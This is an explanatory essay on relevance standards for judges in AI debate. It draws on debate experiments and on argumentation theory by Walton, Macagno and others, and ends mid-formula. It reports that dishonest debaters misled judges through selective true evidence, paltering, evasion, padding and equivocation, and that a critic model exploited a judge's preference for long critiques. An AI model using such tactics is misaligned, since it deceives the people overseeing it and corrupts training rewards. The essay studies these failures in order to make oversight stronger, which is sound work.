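# Relevance standards for assertions in AI debate

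## How AI debate works and why relevance matters in it

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully check. Two AI systems argue over a question in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, and the judge's verdict usually becomes the reward that trains them. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method. The judge sees little of the underlying work and much of what the debaters choose to assert about it, so the outcome depends heavily on which assertions the judge treats as relevant to the question. A relevance standard is a rule for deciding which assertions are relevant.

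AI debate is meant to address the problem of scalable oversight. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) define this as the problem of giving AI systems accurate feedback during training when human judges have limited skill and time. Developers train models by rewarding outputs that a judge approves of. If the judge cannot tell a sound research report from one that only looks sound, training teaches the model to produce reports that look sound, whether or not they are.

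Irving and colleagues describe tasks of increasing difficulty. A person can show a robot how to pick up a block. Hardly anyone could demonstrate a backflip in a robot's unfamiliar body, but people can recognise a good one, and their approval is enough to train the robot. On harder tasks, people can't reliably recognise a good answer either, because it may contain a flaw too subtle for the human judge to notice. Another AI system could point out the flaw, but the judge may be unable to tell a real flaw from a spurious one, so the criticised system needs a chance to respond. Debate continues this exchange until the judge knows enough to decide.

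### The 2018 game

The simplest version has five steps:

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner.
5. One debater gains exactly what the other loses, which makes the game zero-sum.

The judge also needs an instruction for step 4. Irving and colleagues suggest, "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The word "useful" is already a relevance standard, though a very loose one.

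Their example is the question "Where should I go on vacation?" Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would side with Bob. Alice then objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, which rules Bali out, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side resigns because it has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. If Alice resigns, Bob receives a reward and Alice receives an equal loss. Training then makes play like Bob's more likely and play like Alice's less likely. A single network can play both sides, which is called self-play.

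Debaters automatically lose for some replies. If Alice had answered "Bali" by switching from Alaska to Hawaii, she should have lost regardless of Hawaii's merits, because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska. The debaters also follow one line of argument instead of listing everything relevant to the choice of holiday, such as Bali's nicer beaches, Alaska's warm summers or the fact that it is currently February. The complete case for an answer is a tree of all possible points and counterpoints, which is far too large for anyone to read. But if both debaters always choose their strongest move, the single path they take is evidence about the whole tree.

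A little notation makes this exact. Let H(q, x, y) be the verdict on question q after Alice says x and Bob replies y, with 1 for Alice and 0 for Bob. Alice can force a win when

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

that is, when some statement of hers survives every possible reply. Longer debates add further alternating quantifiers. If the number of statements may grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play before a judge capable only of quick (polynomial-time) checks can settle any problem in PSPACE. That is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes, and it is thought to be far larger than what the judge could settle alone. Irving and colleagues offer the result as an analogy, since human judges are not algorithms and trained debaters do not play optimally.

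With real judges, the proposal rests on the empirical claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." One threat to this claim is the obfuscated argument, which Buhl and colleagues describe as having a flaw that neither debater can feasibly find. Later protocols try to deal with this partly through recursion, in which one disputed claim becomes the subject of the next round.

### Proposer-critic debate

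In many recent experiments, only one debater puts forward an answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) calls one such format proposer-critic debate. A proposer produces a solution and argues for it, a critic agrees or disagrees, and the judge rules on the solution. Neither debater has to defend a position it thinks is false. Other experiments assign sides. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave each debater one of two statements, one true and one false, to argue for.

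*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind training experiment in which a critic's reward depends on a judge's votes. Alice writes a solution to a mathematics problem, ending in a final answer, and Bob writes a critique of it. The judge, a weaker model, reads the problem, solution and critique, and votes on whether Alice's final answer is correct. The experimenters sample this vote eight times. If Alice wins a fraction r of the votes, she receives a reward of r and Bob receives 1 − r, so six votes out of eight give her 0.75 and him 0.25. The two rewards add up to one instead of zero, which leaves the best strategies unchanged. If Bob's critique exceeds a word limit, he also loses reward in proportion to the excess.

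### Training a model and answering a question

That experiment uses debate only to produce a reward. Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain the design in a post with the same title as the paper. At deployment, they keep only Alice's first response. They compare Bob to a highly motivated defence attorney and accept that he may lie, as long as the pressure he exerts makes Alice's first response correct. Likewise, in the 2018 proposal, a user of the trained system needs only the answers from step 2.

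In debate at inference time, the models have finished training, the full debate takes place for each new question, and someone relies on the verdict. Carro and colleagues ran all their debates this way. If Bob fools the judge with a lie at inference time, the harm is immediate, while in training the lie matters because it distorts the reward, an effect that adds up over many debates. A relevance rule at inference time should therefore help the judge get the current question right, while one used in training should make good argument the strategy that earns reward over thousands of questions.

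"Debate" also refers to methods in which several models discuss a problem and take a majority vote. Elasky and colleagues distinguish these methods from debate before a judge, which is the only kind discussed here.

### Consultancy

Researchers measure what an opponent adds by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues to the judge. In the version that Carro and colleagues ran, the consultant defends an assigned statement, which is correct in one run and incorrect in another, while the judge asks questions. Their topics were scientific and technological developments that few laypeople know about. Human judges picked the correct statement 41.3% of the time before a debate and 57.6% after it. With consultancy, their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not a significant change. Results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from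 84.9% to 90.4% after debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that fall narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Forcing a consultant to defend wrong answers may make the baseline look worse than it needs to. Elasky and colleagues therefore prefer open consultancy, where the proposer argues for its own solution and faces no critic.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), which draws on experiments from 2023, reports that many of the judges' errors in human consultancies arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence, which a consultant can do without lying.

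### Why true assertions are not enough

In the first debate experiment, Irving and colleagues showed two programs a handwritten digit that the judge, an image classifier, could not see. One program argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels, six in all. Neither could fake a pixel, so every move was true. The classifier was 59.4% accurate when given six random pixels, and debate raised this to 88.9% when both sides committed to a digit in advance. On the remaining images, about one in nine, the dishonest program won just by choosing which pixels to reveal.

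People can be influenced in the same way. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had participants talk with a chatbot about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. When the researchers told GPT-4o to argue for the theory, belief rose by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale. In a separate study, they also told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments, and belief still rose by 4.6 points. Part of the drop came from conversations in which the model refused to argue for the theory. When it did argue for the theory, about 64% of the original effect remained. A fact-checking model rated 5.9% of the claims for the conspiracies as false, but falsehoods probably do not explain the remaining effect, because the most accurate quarter of those conversations still raised belief by 5.1 points on average. The result applies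 more directly to consultancy than to debate, because no opponent was present to supply missing context.

Paltering is using true statements to mislead. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) give the example of an assistant that mentions an investment fund's strong past returns but omits its high risks. They found that training on human feedback made paltering more frequent and more harmful in the older Llama models they tested. Other methods that reward a judge's approval may have the same effect. Their classification also includes vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement, and fluent language that adds no substance.

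All of these can happen in the vacation debate. If Alice says that the standard passport service is too slow but leaves out the expedited one, she misleads the judge even if her claim is true. If Bob answers the passport objection by praising Bali's beaches, he evades it, using up a turn on a true remark about the right island. And if he mentions the expedited service among twenty true facts about Indonesia, the judge may miss the only fact that settles the point. A rule against false statements would not prevent any of this. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that even when correct verdicts are guaranteed, debaters can still choose which true claims to present, how to frame them and in what order.

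### Admission, weight and reward

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes debate protocols as rules that constrain the debaters and specify how the judge should evaluate their arguments. These rules can apply a relevance standard to three separate decisions: which assertions the judge sees (admission), how much an admitted assertion affects the verdict (weight), and what a debater gains or loses by making it (reward).

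Admission rules are easy to overlook because they often look like set-up. Kenton and colleagues hide both debaters' private reasoning from the judge. In the digit game, debaters could reveal only nonzero pixels, which make up the strokes of the digit. The dishonest side did especially well at passing off a 5 as an 8. An honest debater could have refuted that by revealing an empty spot where an 8 would have a stroke, but the rules did not allow it. Irving and colleagues think this restriction probably explains why that lie worked so well. If so, the rule excluded the most probative evidence in the game.

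How much weight an assertion carries depends on how the judge treats it. Kenton and colleagues ask their judge to rule on Alice's final answer, not her reasoning, so a true complaint about a clumsy step should carry no weight when the answer is correct. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge also treated the critic's speech as a claim to verify. Both conditions held in three of their five pairings of models, and in those debate beat consultancy. In the other two, the judges tended to treat the critic's disagreement as evidence in itself, checked much less, and gained nothing. Five pairings is a small sample, and Elasky and colleagues call the pattern a hypothesis.

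If the reward depends only on who wins, a debater who is behind has reason to gamble on something misleading, because losing badly is penalized no more than losing narrowly. Irving and colleagues suggest that a graded score between −1 and 1 could discourage such gambles, though it would demand more of the judge.

A relevance standard that suits one of these decisions can be harmful in another. For example, the assertion that it is currently February has no bearing by itself on whether to visit Alaska or Bali. Combined with the assertion that Alaska is pleasantly warm in the summer, it becomes a reason not to go to Alaska now. A rule that admitted only obviously relevant assertions would exclude the date and the argument that depends on it, so the admission rule should probably allow assertions whose relevance isn't clear yet. But if the reward were equally generous, debaters would be rewarded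 for stating facts like the date even when those facts never became relevant.

Bob's critiques have a word limit because, in early runs without one, Kenton and colleagues saw them grow until he won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's weakness for long text. The limit restored the balance, but Brown-Cohen and Kenton worry that it may also keep out substantive criticism, in which case the judge would miss subtle flaws in Alice's work.

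Penalties for misleading the judge create a similar conflict. Irving and colleagues would let the judge punish misleading behaviour that the opponent has exposed, even if the verdict no longer answers the original question. That makes sense for teaching debaters, but much less for a person who needs the answer, because the side that was right about the main question can lose over one bad argument. The penalty can also cause problems in training. Kenton and colleagues also tested a longer debate in which Alice rebuts Bob's critique, and her rebuttal and her solution receive the same reward. If the judge marked her down for an evasive rebuttal, the penalty would also fall on a correct solution.

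## Local and global, direct and indirect relevance

A relevance rule has to specify what assertions must be relevant to and what sort of connection counts. Much of the vocabulary comes from Douglas Walton, a philosopher who studied how people argue in conversations, courtrooms and parliaments. Macagno (2008), in *Dialectical Relevance and Dialogical Context in Walton’s Pragmatic Theory*, lists four kinds of relevance Walton distinguished in 1989: global, local, subject-matter and probative.

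Global relevance concerns the overall direction of a discussion, so an argument is globally relevant if it helps to establish or refute the thesis in dispute. Local relevance concerns a single move. For example, an answer is locally relevant if it relates to the question asked and does what an answer should do at that point. In AI debate, the thesis in dispute is an answer to the main question, and the local target is the claim, question or objection a debater has just raised. In the vacation debate, Bob's remark about the expedited service is locally relevant to Alice's passport objection, while his praise of Bali's beaches is only globally relevant.

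### Sharing a subject and proving a point

Subject-matter relevance, which Walton also called topical relevance, only requires two statements to be about the same thing. "Bob ate two bananas" and "Bananas are yellow" are both about bananas, but neither is a reason to believe or doubt the other. Probative relevance requires such a reason. In *Profiles of Dialogue for Relevance*, Walton and Macagno (2016) define P as probatively relevant to Q if some sequence of argument for or against Q starts at P or contains it.

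One of their examples is a speech in which the Canadian senator Paul Martin defended his home town of Windsor after a novelist called it "grimy". Martin said that Windsor had one of the best flower parks in Canada, fine schools, and hard-working and tolerant people. The flower park is some evidence against grime. The schools and the people reflect well on Windsor, but a grimy city could have both.

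A topical connection can also be mistaken for a probative one when someone challenges a speaker's relevance. During a debate on family allowances in the Canadian House of Commons, a member attacked the government over cans of substandard tuna. When the Speaker asked why they were debating tuna, the member answered that both matters concerned the health and welfare of Canadians, which was true but gave no reason to vote either way on family allowances. He then added that the families who would lose money were "often surviving on tuna". Walton and Macagno accept this as a link, but a very weak one, because he offered no evidence for it. Almost any two statements share a subject if the subject is broad enough, so a judge who asks a debater for a link should expect a reason and not accept a common theme.

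### Direct and indirect relevance

Relevance can also be classified by how many arguments connect an assertion to a claim. Walton and Macagno call relevance direct when a single argument leads from a set of premises to the conclusion, and indirect when several arguments form a chain, with the conclusion of one serving as a premise of another. In a courtroom example, a witness is ready to testify that she saw the defendant looking at a bank a week before the robbery. This proves little by itself, since many people pass a bank. The prosecutor argues that the defendant was casing the bank, which would suggest that he was planning the robbery, which would support the charge that he committed it.

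They describe indirect relevance as a sequence with "more than two arguments joined together", so a chain of exactly two arguments is neither direct nor indirect. This is probably a slip, because in a chain of two, the first argument's conclusion already serves as a premise of the second. Calling relevance direct when there are no intermediate claims and indirect when there is at least one would fix this. They also write that indirect relevance can refer to an adjacent move in a dialogue, such as a question and its reply. That is puzzling, because a good reply bears directly on its question. They may mean that the reply bears on the ultimate conclusion only through the question.

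Direct relevance is different from local relevance, though the two are easy to confuse. An assertion can settle the main question in one step while ignoring the objection just raised, and an answer to that objection may take three steps.

Longer chains are usually weaker because each step is another place where the argument can fail. But Macagno (2018) argues in *Assessing relevance* that the strength of relevance also depends on the type of reasoning used at each step and on whether the listener can accept the unstated premises. A mathematical proof can have hundreds of steps without becoming weaker, while the tuna argument fails because of a single bad premise. Likelihood ratios are one way to quantify this difference.

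Macagno also discusses an example from the philosopher Paul Grice. A driver says, "I am out of petrol," and a passer-by replies, "There is a garage round the corner." The reply doesn't mention petrol, but the driver can work out that garages sell it and that this one is probably open. So a reply that seems to miss the point may be an indirect answer, and a judge should look for the missing steps before calling it an evasion.

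### Why relevance depends on the purpose of the dialogue

In Walton's theory, whether a move in an argument is relevant depends on the purpose of the conversation. Walton and Macagno (2007), in *Types of Dialogue, Dialectical Relevance and Textual Congruity*, describe six types of dialogue: persuasion, negotiation, inquiry, deliberation, information-seeking and eristic dialogue (verbal fighting). In one example, a union leader arguing for a pay rise warns that the workers may strike without one. This is relevant in a negotiation, because the board has to decide what a deal is worth. If the two sides are trying to establish whether the workers deserve the rise, the threat is irrelevant because it isn't evidence that they do.

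The exact wording of the question matters for the same reason. In an example from the 2016 paper, a friend says that Brand X coffee tastes better than Brand Y, and someone answers that she must be wrong because the company behind Brand X also made a product that killed thousands of children. Walton and Macagno point out that this is irrelevant to how the coffee tastes but a serious consideration in deciding whether to buy it. Similarly, the passport objection can settle where the traveller should go, but it would be irrelevant if the main question were which place is warmer.

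AI debate doesn't fit neatly into one type of dialogue. Walton and Macagno classify ordinary debate as a mixture of persuasion and eristic dialogue in front of a third party the participants want to influence. That describes the debaters well enough, since each gains what the other loses. But the developer who set up the debate wants a correct verdict, and in that respect the debate is closer to an inquiry. A relevance standard has to follow the developer's aim, because if it followed the debaters' aim, anything that moved the judge would count as relevant, including an insult to the opponent.

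This is also a reason not to define relevance by an assertion's effect on the judge. In Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson's relevance theory, an influential account of how people understand one another, information is more relevant to a hearer the more it changes the hearer's assumptions and the less effort it takes to process. Walton and Macagno object that the remark about the coffee company would count as relevant on this definition because it changes the hearer's picture of the world, even though it gives no information about taste. The objection is stronger in AI debate, because a debater who exploits the judge's errors changes the judge's assumptions very effectively, so judge hacking would count as relevant under this standard.

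### A different meaning of "local"

Researchers who use computers to assess arguments have their own version of the local and global distinction. Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017), in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*, reviewed existing theories of good argument and combined them into a scheme of 15 qualities. Six of these form two matching sets:

| | Local: is the argument logically good? | Global: does it help to resolve the issue? |
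|---|---|---|
| Acceptability | The premises are worth believing | The audience can accept the argument and the way it is put |
| Relevance | The premises support the conclusion | The argument contributes to resolving the issue |
| Sufficiency | The premises give enough reason to accept the conclusion | The argument rebuts the counterarguments one could expect |

*Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) calls this the most commonly adopted scheme in the field. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) draws on the scheme's definitions to have language models compare arguments in pairs.

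The scheme takes its idea of global relevance partly from Walton, and the two accounts roughly agree on it, but they differ on local relevance. For Walton, local relevance connects a move to the point it is supposed to address, while for Wachsmuth and colleagues it connects a premise to the conclusion of its own argument, so a reader can judge it without knowing what anyone said before.

An argument they quote against the death penalty shows the difference. Its premises are that everyone has a right to life, even murderers, and that an execution violates that right. Suppose a debater gives this argument in reply to the question "Does the death penalty deter murder?" The premises support the conclusion, and the argument contributes to the wider issue, so it passes both of the scheme's relevance tests. But it fails Walton's local test because it doesn't answer the question. The scheme's closest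 criterion is global sufficiency, which concerns rebuttals in general and not the particular question just asked. An AI judge given only the scheme's definitions could therefore rate an evasive reply as highly relevant. Walton's sense of "local" is more useful in a debate, where each turn should respond to the last.

The two traditions also treat false statements differently. According to Walton and Macagno, an argument can lose its relevance because one of its premises is false. Martin's remark about Windsor's schools would count against the claim that Windsor is grimy if cities with fine schools were never grimy, but that unstated premise is false. By contrast, *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (2024) gives simplified definitions for the 2017 scheme, under which a reader assumes that the stated reasons are true and then asks whether they are relevant. This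 seems better suited to AI debate, provided that the reader assumes only the truth of what the debater asserts and not its link to the conclusion. If Bob falsely asserted that Alaska had closed its borders to tourists, his assertion would be highly relevant, and Alice would need to refute it. To dismiss it as irrelevant because it was false, the judge would first have to know that it was false, and the debate exists because the judge often doesn't know such things.

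Relevance is hard to judge even with these definitions. Three experts who co-wrote the 2017 paper scored its 320 arguments from 1 to 3 on each quality. *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments* (2020) reports that their agreement ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, depending on the quality, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. If the people who wrote the definitions disagree this much, a reward based on a single judge's rating of relevance would probably be noisy.

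### The floating ice cube

In late 2019, a team at OpenAI tested debate with people in place of AI systems. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates in which one person honestly defended the correct answer to a physics question and another defended a worse one, in front of a judge who didn't know the subject well. In one debate, the question was whether the water level would rise, fall or stay the same after a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside melted.

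The water level stays the same when floating ice with a bubble in it melts. Jefferson Lab's *Frostbite Theater* explains that ordinary floating ice displaces water equal to its own weight, then melts into that same weight of water. The bubble makes no difference. The question comes from the book *Thinking Physics*, and neorich relays the book's reasoning in a forum post, *icebergs in baths what happens to water level*. If the bubble were moved to the top of the ice, the weight wouldn't change, so neither would the displacement. Popping the bubble there wouldn't change them either, and would leave ordinary ice.

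neorich wasn't satisfied. Air has weight too, so the ice must displace a little extra water to support the air inside it. When the ice melts, that air escapes into the atmosphere and leaves nothing behind to replace the extra water, so the level should fall slightly. The objection is reasonable, but it overlooks the air outside. A cube with a bubble in it is bigger than the same ice without one and pushes aside more of the surrounding air, which buoys it up. If the trapped air is as dense as the air outside, the extra lift equals its weight and the two cancel.

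Suppose that Alice is defending the correct answer and Bob has just raised this objection. Either of them might then make one of five assertions, all of them true:

| Assertion | Bearing on Bob's objection (local) | Bearing on the main question (global) |
|---|---|---|
| The ice melts into just enough water to fill the space it took up below the surface. | Doesn't answer it | Direct |
| A floating object displaces its own weight of water. | Doesn't answer it, since Bob relies on the same principle | Indirect, through the assertion above |
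| The outside air lifts the cube by as much as the trapped air weighs. | Answers it directly | Indirect, by removing a reason to think the level falls |
| A football weighs more after someone pumps it up. | Supports it, by showing that air has weight | None, once the lift from the outside air is taken into account |
| Trapped air can make ice look cloudy. | None | None |

The remark about cloudy ice is true and on topic, but it proves nothing. The debate is about ice, air and bubbles, so a judge who looked for shared vocabulary would accept the remark. The principle that a floating object displaces its own weight needs one intermediate claim to reach the answer, so it is an example of the two-argument chain that Walton and Macagno's wording leaves out.

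The football point is harder to classify. Until someone mentions the lift from the outside air, it looks like the start of a good argument that the level falls. Air has weight, so the cube carries extra weight and displaces extra water. Alice's reply defeats this argument, and from then on further evidence that air has weight is useless. An assertion can therefore stop being relevant to the main question partway through a debate, even though its connection to the claim it supports hasn't changed.

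### A question in reply to a question

Barnes and colleagues published an exchange about an iceberg version of the puzzle. The honest debater asks the other to imagine that the ice has frozen unevenly, so that its density varies, and asks whether the water level would still stay the same after melting. The dishonest debater asks what it means for the density to vary and whether the overall density stays constant, without answering yes or no. The dishonest debater then adds, "Also, Q for you", and asks why the honest debater gives the same answer for "A" and "W" when their densities are different. "A" probably stands for an iceberg with an air bubble and "W" for one with a bubble of unfrozen water, which are the first two cases in the book.

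According to Barnes and colleagues, the dishonest debater was pretending not to understand in order to stall, and added the last question to gain control of the debate. The debater probably stalled because a bubble of air is an extreme case of uneven density, so agreeing that the level stays the same however the density varies would almost concede the main question. The honest debater's question was indirectly relevant and only a step or two from the answer, though it might have seemed like a digression because it described ice that wasn't in the original puzzle.

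Asking for clarification is often legitimate. To tell when it isn't, a judge can check whether the answer depends on the point to be clarified. Here it doesn't, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water whether or not its overall density has changed. The dishonest debater could have answered for both cases at once.

The question about A and W isn't an answer, but it is a more effective evasion because it is clearly relevant by the global standard. A judge who is unsure about the bubble ought to wonder why air and water give the same result, and the explanation would help settle the debate. Walton and Macagno analyse a similar move, in which a wife offers to cook if her husband washes the dishes and he says, "Why should I?" His question is about the dishes, but it isn't a reply to her offer.

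### How evasion and padding escape

Evasion is often globally relevant but locally irrelevant. It appeals to a debater who is losing a point, because he can drop it and return to his best argument on the main question. Barnes and colleagues found that their debaters often repeated slightly different versions of the most compelling part of their case instead of examining the disagreement, and the judge struggled to track which objections anyone had answered. The researchers responded by changing the protocol, partly through recursion.

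Padding can be locally relevant but globally irrelevant. Ten more demonstrations that air has weight would each support the claim at issue, but none would affect the answer. In a simpler example from Macagno, Bob has never eaten fruit before, so the fact that he ate two bananas is evidence that he is changing his diet, but neither the fact nor the conclusion would be relevant to a discussion of Germany's economic growth. Padding also takes effort to process, which relevance theory describes well even if its definition of relevance doesn't suit debate. Macagno repeats an example from Sperber and Wilson, in which a warning about a couple's risk of passing on a hereditary disease also mentions that 1967 was a great year for French wines. The listener has to work harder to find the warning, and the remark about wine adds nothing to it.

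A dishonest debater can also satisfy the local standard with replies that don't support his conclusion. In one argument from the OpenAI debates, air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases, and so the water spills over. "The iceberg" can mean the ice alone or the ice together with the air. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but that doesn't make the water spill, because the air was already taking up space. The water would spill if the total displacement of ice and air increased, but it doesn't. When the opponent challenges the increase, the debater defends the first meaning, and when the opponent challenges the spill, the debater switches to the second. Each reply addresses the challenge just made, but neither gives the judge a reason to think that the water level rises.

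A judge who asks only whether an assertion bears on the main question will therefore accept the question about A and W, while one who asks only whether it responds to the last point will accept the reply about football. Some theorists would object that the two standards can't be separated in this way. Macagno holds that global relevance depends on local relevance, because a dialogue can't reach its conclusion through moves that have nothing to do with one another. Wachsmuth and colleagues write that global relevance implicitly excludes fallacious moves. Both claims are plausible for a discussion as a whole, and a debate in which nobody answered anything would settle very little. But a judge has to assess assertions one at a time, and a single evasive remark can still be evidence about the main question.

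Requiring every assertion to pass both tests would be too strict. An opening argument has no earlier point to respond to, and a debater who has just answered an objection should be free to raise something new. A more workable version would apply the global test to each assertion and the local test to the turn as a whole, so that some part of the turn must answer the point raised. The dishonest debater could then have asked about A and W, as long as they also said in that turn whether the level would change if the ice had frozen unevenly.

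## Measuring how much an indirect claim proves

An assertion often bears only slightly on the main question, and a judge who has to weigh dozens of assertions needs to know how much each one proves. Pandya (2025), in *Relevance, Probative Value, and Preponderance of the Evidence*, finds everyday words like "weak" and "strong" too vague and asks instead how probable the evidence would be if the fact at issue were true. The likelihood ratio divides that probability by the probability of the same evidence if the fact were false.

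Lempert (1977), in *Modeling Relevance*, used this ratio to explain what makes evidence relevant in a criminal trial. He started from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a belief in light of new evidence. For a claim H and evidence E, it can take the form

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)] × [P(H) / P(not H)],

where P(E | H) means the probability of E if H is true. The last fraction is the odds on H before the evidence, the left-hand side is the odds afterwards, and the fraction in the middle is the likelihood ratio.

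Suppose a juror thinks a defendant is as likely to be guilty as innocent. The prosecution then proves that the culprit left type A blood at the scene, that the defendant has type A blood, and that half of the possible suspects do too. The probability of a match is 1 if he is guilty and 0.5 if he is innocent, so the ratio of the two probabilities is 2. The odds of guilt go from 1:1 to 2:1, which is a probability of about 67%. Now suppose the prosecution shows that the defendant votes for a liberal candidate, as one in ten people in his town do. If liberals are as likely as anyone else to commit the crime, the probability that he votes this way is 0.1 whether or not he is guilty, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

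This gives probative relevance an exact meaning, which Lempert considers equivalent to the definition in American evidence law. E is irrelevant to H when the ratio is 1, supports H when above 1, and counts against H when below 1. The sizes of the two probabilities don't matter by themselves. In another of Lempert's examples, one assailant in 500 is a heroin addict, compared with one in 1,000 people who never commit assault. Learning that the defendant is an addict should double the odds that he is guilty, even though very few assailants are addicts.

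The ratio compares a claim with its negation, but a debate may have more than two possible answers. The water in the ice cube puzzle could rise, fall or stay the same. If Alice says it stays the same and Bob says it falls, a proof that it doesn't rise makes both of them more likely to be right without favouring either. The proof is relevant to whether Alice's answer is true, but not to which debater has the better answer. *A Logic for Reasoning about Evidence* (2014) notes that the logarithm of the ratio has the same limitation and proposes a measure that handles several hypotheses at once.

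### One intermediate claim

Suppose that Alice has solved a mathematics problem and the main question is whether her final answer is correct. Call this H. Her solution depends on a difficult step, and M is the claim that the step is valid. She tests the step on some numbers, and E is the fact that it passes the test. The probabilities below are made up for illustration:

- P(M | H) = 0.8 and P(M | not H) = 0.2. A solution with a correct answer usually has a valid step, and one with a wrong answer usually doesn't.
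- P(E | M) = 0.9 and P(E | not M) = 0.1. A valid step usually passes the test, and an invalid one occasionally passes by luck.

If the judge could see that the step was valid, the ratio would be 0.8/0.2 = 4. But the judge only knows that it passed the test, which could have happened in two ways. Either the step is valid and passed, or it is invalid and passed anyway. Adding the two gives

P(E | H) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74
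P(E | not H) = 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26.

The ratio for E is 0.74/0.26, or about 2.8. If the judge starts with even odds, learning M raises the probability that Alice is right to 80%, and learning E raises it to 74%.

This calculation assumes that E depends on H only through M, so once we know whether the step is valid, the correctness of the final answer makes no further difference to whether the step passes the test. Philosophers then say that M screens off E from H.

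Schum (2013), in *Inference Networks and the Evaluation of Evidence*, gives a formula of the same form for a witness in the trial of Nicola Sacco and Bartolomeo Vanzetti, two anarchists convicted in 1921 of murdering a payroll guard. The witness, Pelser, said he saw Sacco at the scene. His testimony is E, Sacco's presence is M and Sacco's guilt is H. If Sacco shot the guard, he must have been there, so P(M | H) = 1. The jury still had to estimate how likely Sacco was to be there if he was innocent, and how likely Pelser was to report seeing Sacco if Sacco was there and if he was not.

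The test result has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.1 = 9 for the claim that the step is valid, but only 2.8 for the final answer. A debater would naturally prefer to quote the 9, even when the final answer is at issue. *The ultimate issue error in scientific inference* (2024) warns against a similar confusion in forensic science. Evidence may strongly support the claim that the accused left a fingerprint, but its likelihood ratio for that claim isn't its ratio for guilt, which also depends on other evidence such as an alibi. In a debate, the 9 measures local relevance if Bob has just challenged the step, and the 2.8 measures global relevance.

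### Longer chains

The judge might not see the test either. Suppose that Alice's notes record that the step passed, that a summary reports what the notes say, and so on, with every new link as reliable as the test was. At each link, the probability of the new assertion is 0.1 plus 0.8 times the probability of the one before. The ratio falls towards 1:

| Intermediate claims between the assertion and H | Probability if H is true | Probability if H is false | Likelihood ratio |
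|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the step is valid) | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4.0 |
| 1 (it passes the test) | 0.74 | 0.26 | 2.8 |
| 2 (the notes say it passed) | 0.69 | 0.31 | 2.2 |
| 3 (the summary repeats the notes) | 0.65 | 0.35 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 1.1 |

The gap between the two probabilities shrinks by a fifth at every link. If a link were perfectly reliable, with probabilities of 1 and 0 instead of 0.9 and 0.1, the gap wouldn't shrink at all, which is why a long mathematical proof can be as strong as a short one. Shogenji and Roche (2014), in *Dwindling Confirmation*, prove a general version of this result: if M screens off E from H, then E supports H less than it supports M, on a wide range of measures of support. It follows that a chain can't be stronger than its weakest link. According to Schum and Martin (1982), in *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence*, under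 similar conditions a weak link weakens the chain by the same amount wherever it occurs.

Intermediate claims lose more of their value when they are rarely true. Schum and Martin point out that 0.40/0.10 and 0.04/0.01 both equal 4, but evidence for a claim with the second pair of probabilities is worth less. Suppose that M is true in 4% of the cases where H is true and 1% of those where H is false. With the same test as before, the probabilities of E become 0.132 and 0.108, and the ratio drops from 4 to 1.2, because M is so rare that most of the positive results are false positives.

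An example in *A defense of Columbo* (D'Agostini, 2010) shows how large this effect can be. One type of box contains only white balls, and another contains one white ball and twelve black ones. Drawing a white ball favours the first type by a ratio of 13 to 1. But if you only hear the colour from a colleague who lies one time in six, the ratio falls to 3.8 to 1. White balls are so rare in the second type of box that 12 out of every 17 reports of white from it would be lies.

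Without screening off, support can disappear or even reverse along a chain, not just weaken. Roche and Shogenji note in *Confirmation, Transitivity, and Moore* that E may support M and M may support H without E supporting H. Suppose a die roll comes up four. This proves that the roll was at least four, and a roll of at least four is more likely than usual to be at least five. But a four rules out a roll of at least five. A judge who checked each link separately would find no error, so the judge also has to ask whether E affects the probability of H other than through M. The opponent is usually the one with a reason to point this out.

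### What is already settled

The relevance of a claim depends on what the judge already knows. Suppose Bob concedes that Alice's step is valid. The step now has a 0.9 probability of passing the test whether her final answer is right or wrong, so the test result has a ratio of 1 and no longer bears on the main question, like the remark about the football in the ice cube debate. If Bob instead proves that the step is invalid, both probabilities are 0.1 and the ratio is again 1.

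Information theory has a measure for this, called conditional mutual information. If K stands for what is already settled, the conditional mutual information between H and E given K is

I(H; E | K) = Σ P(h, e, k) log₂ [P(h, e | k) / (P(h | k) P(e | k))],

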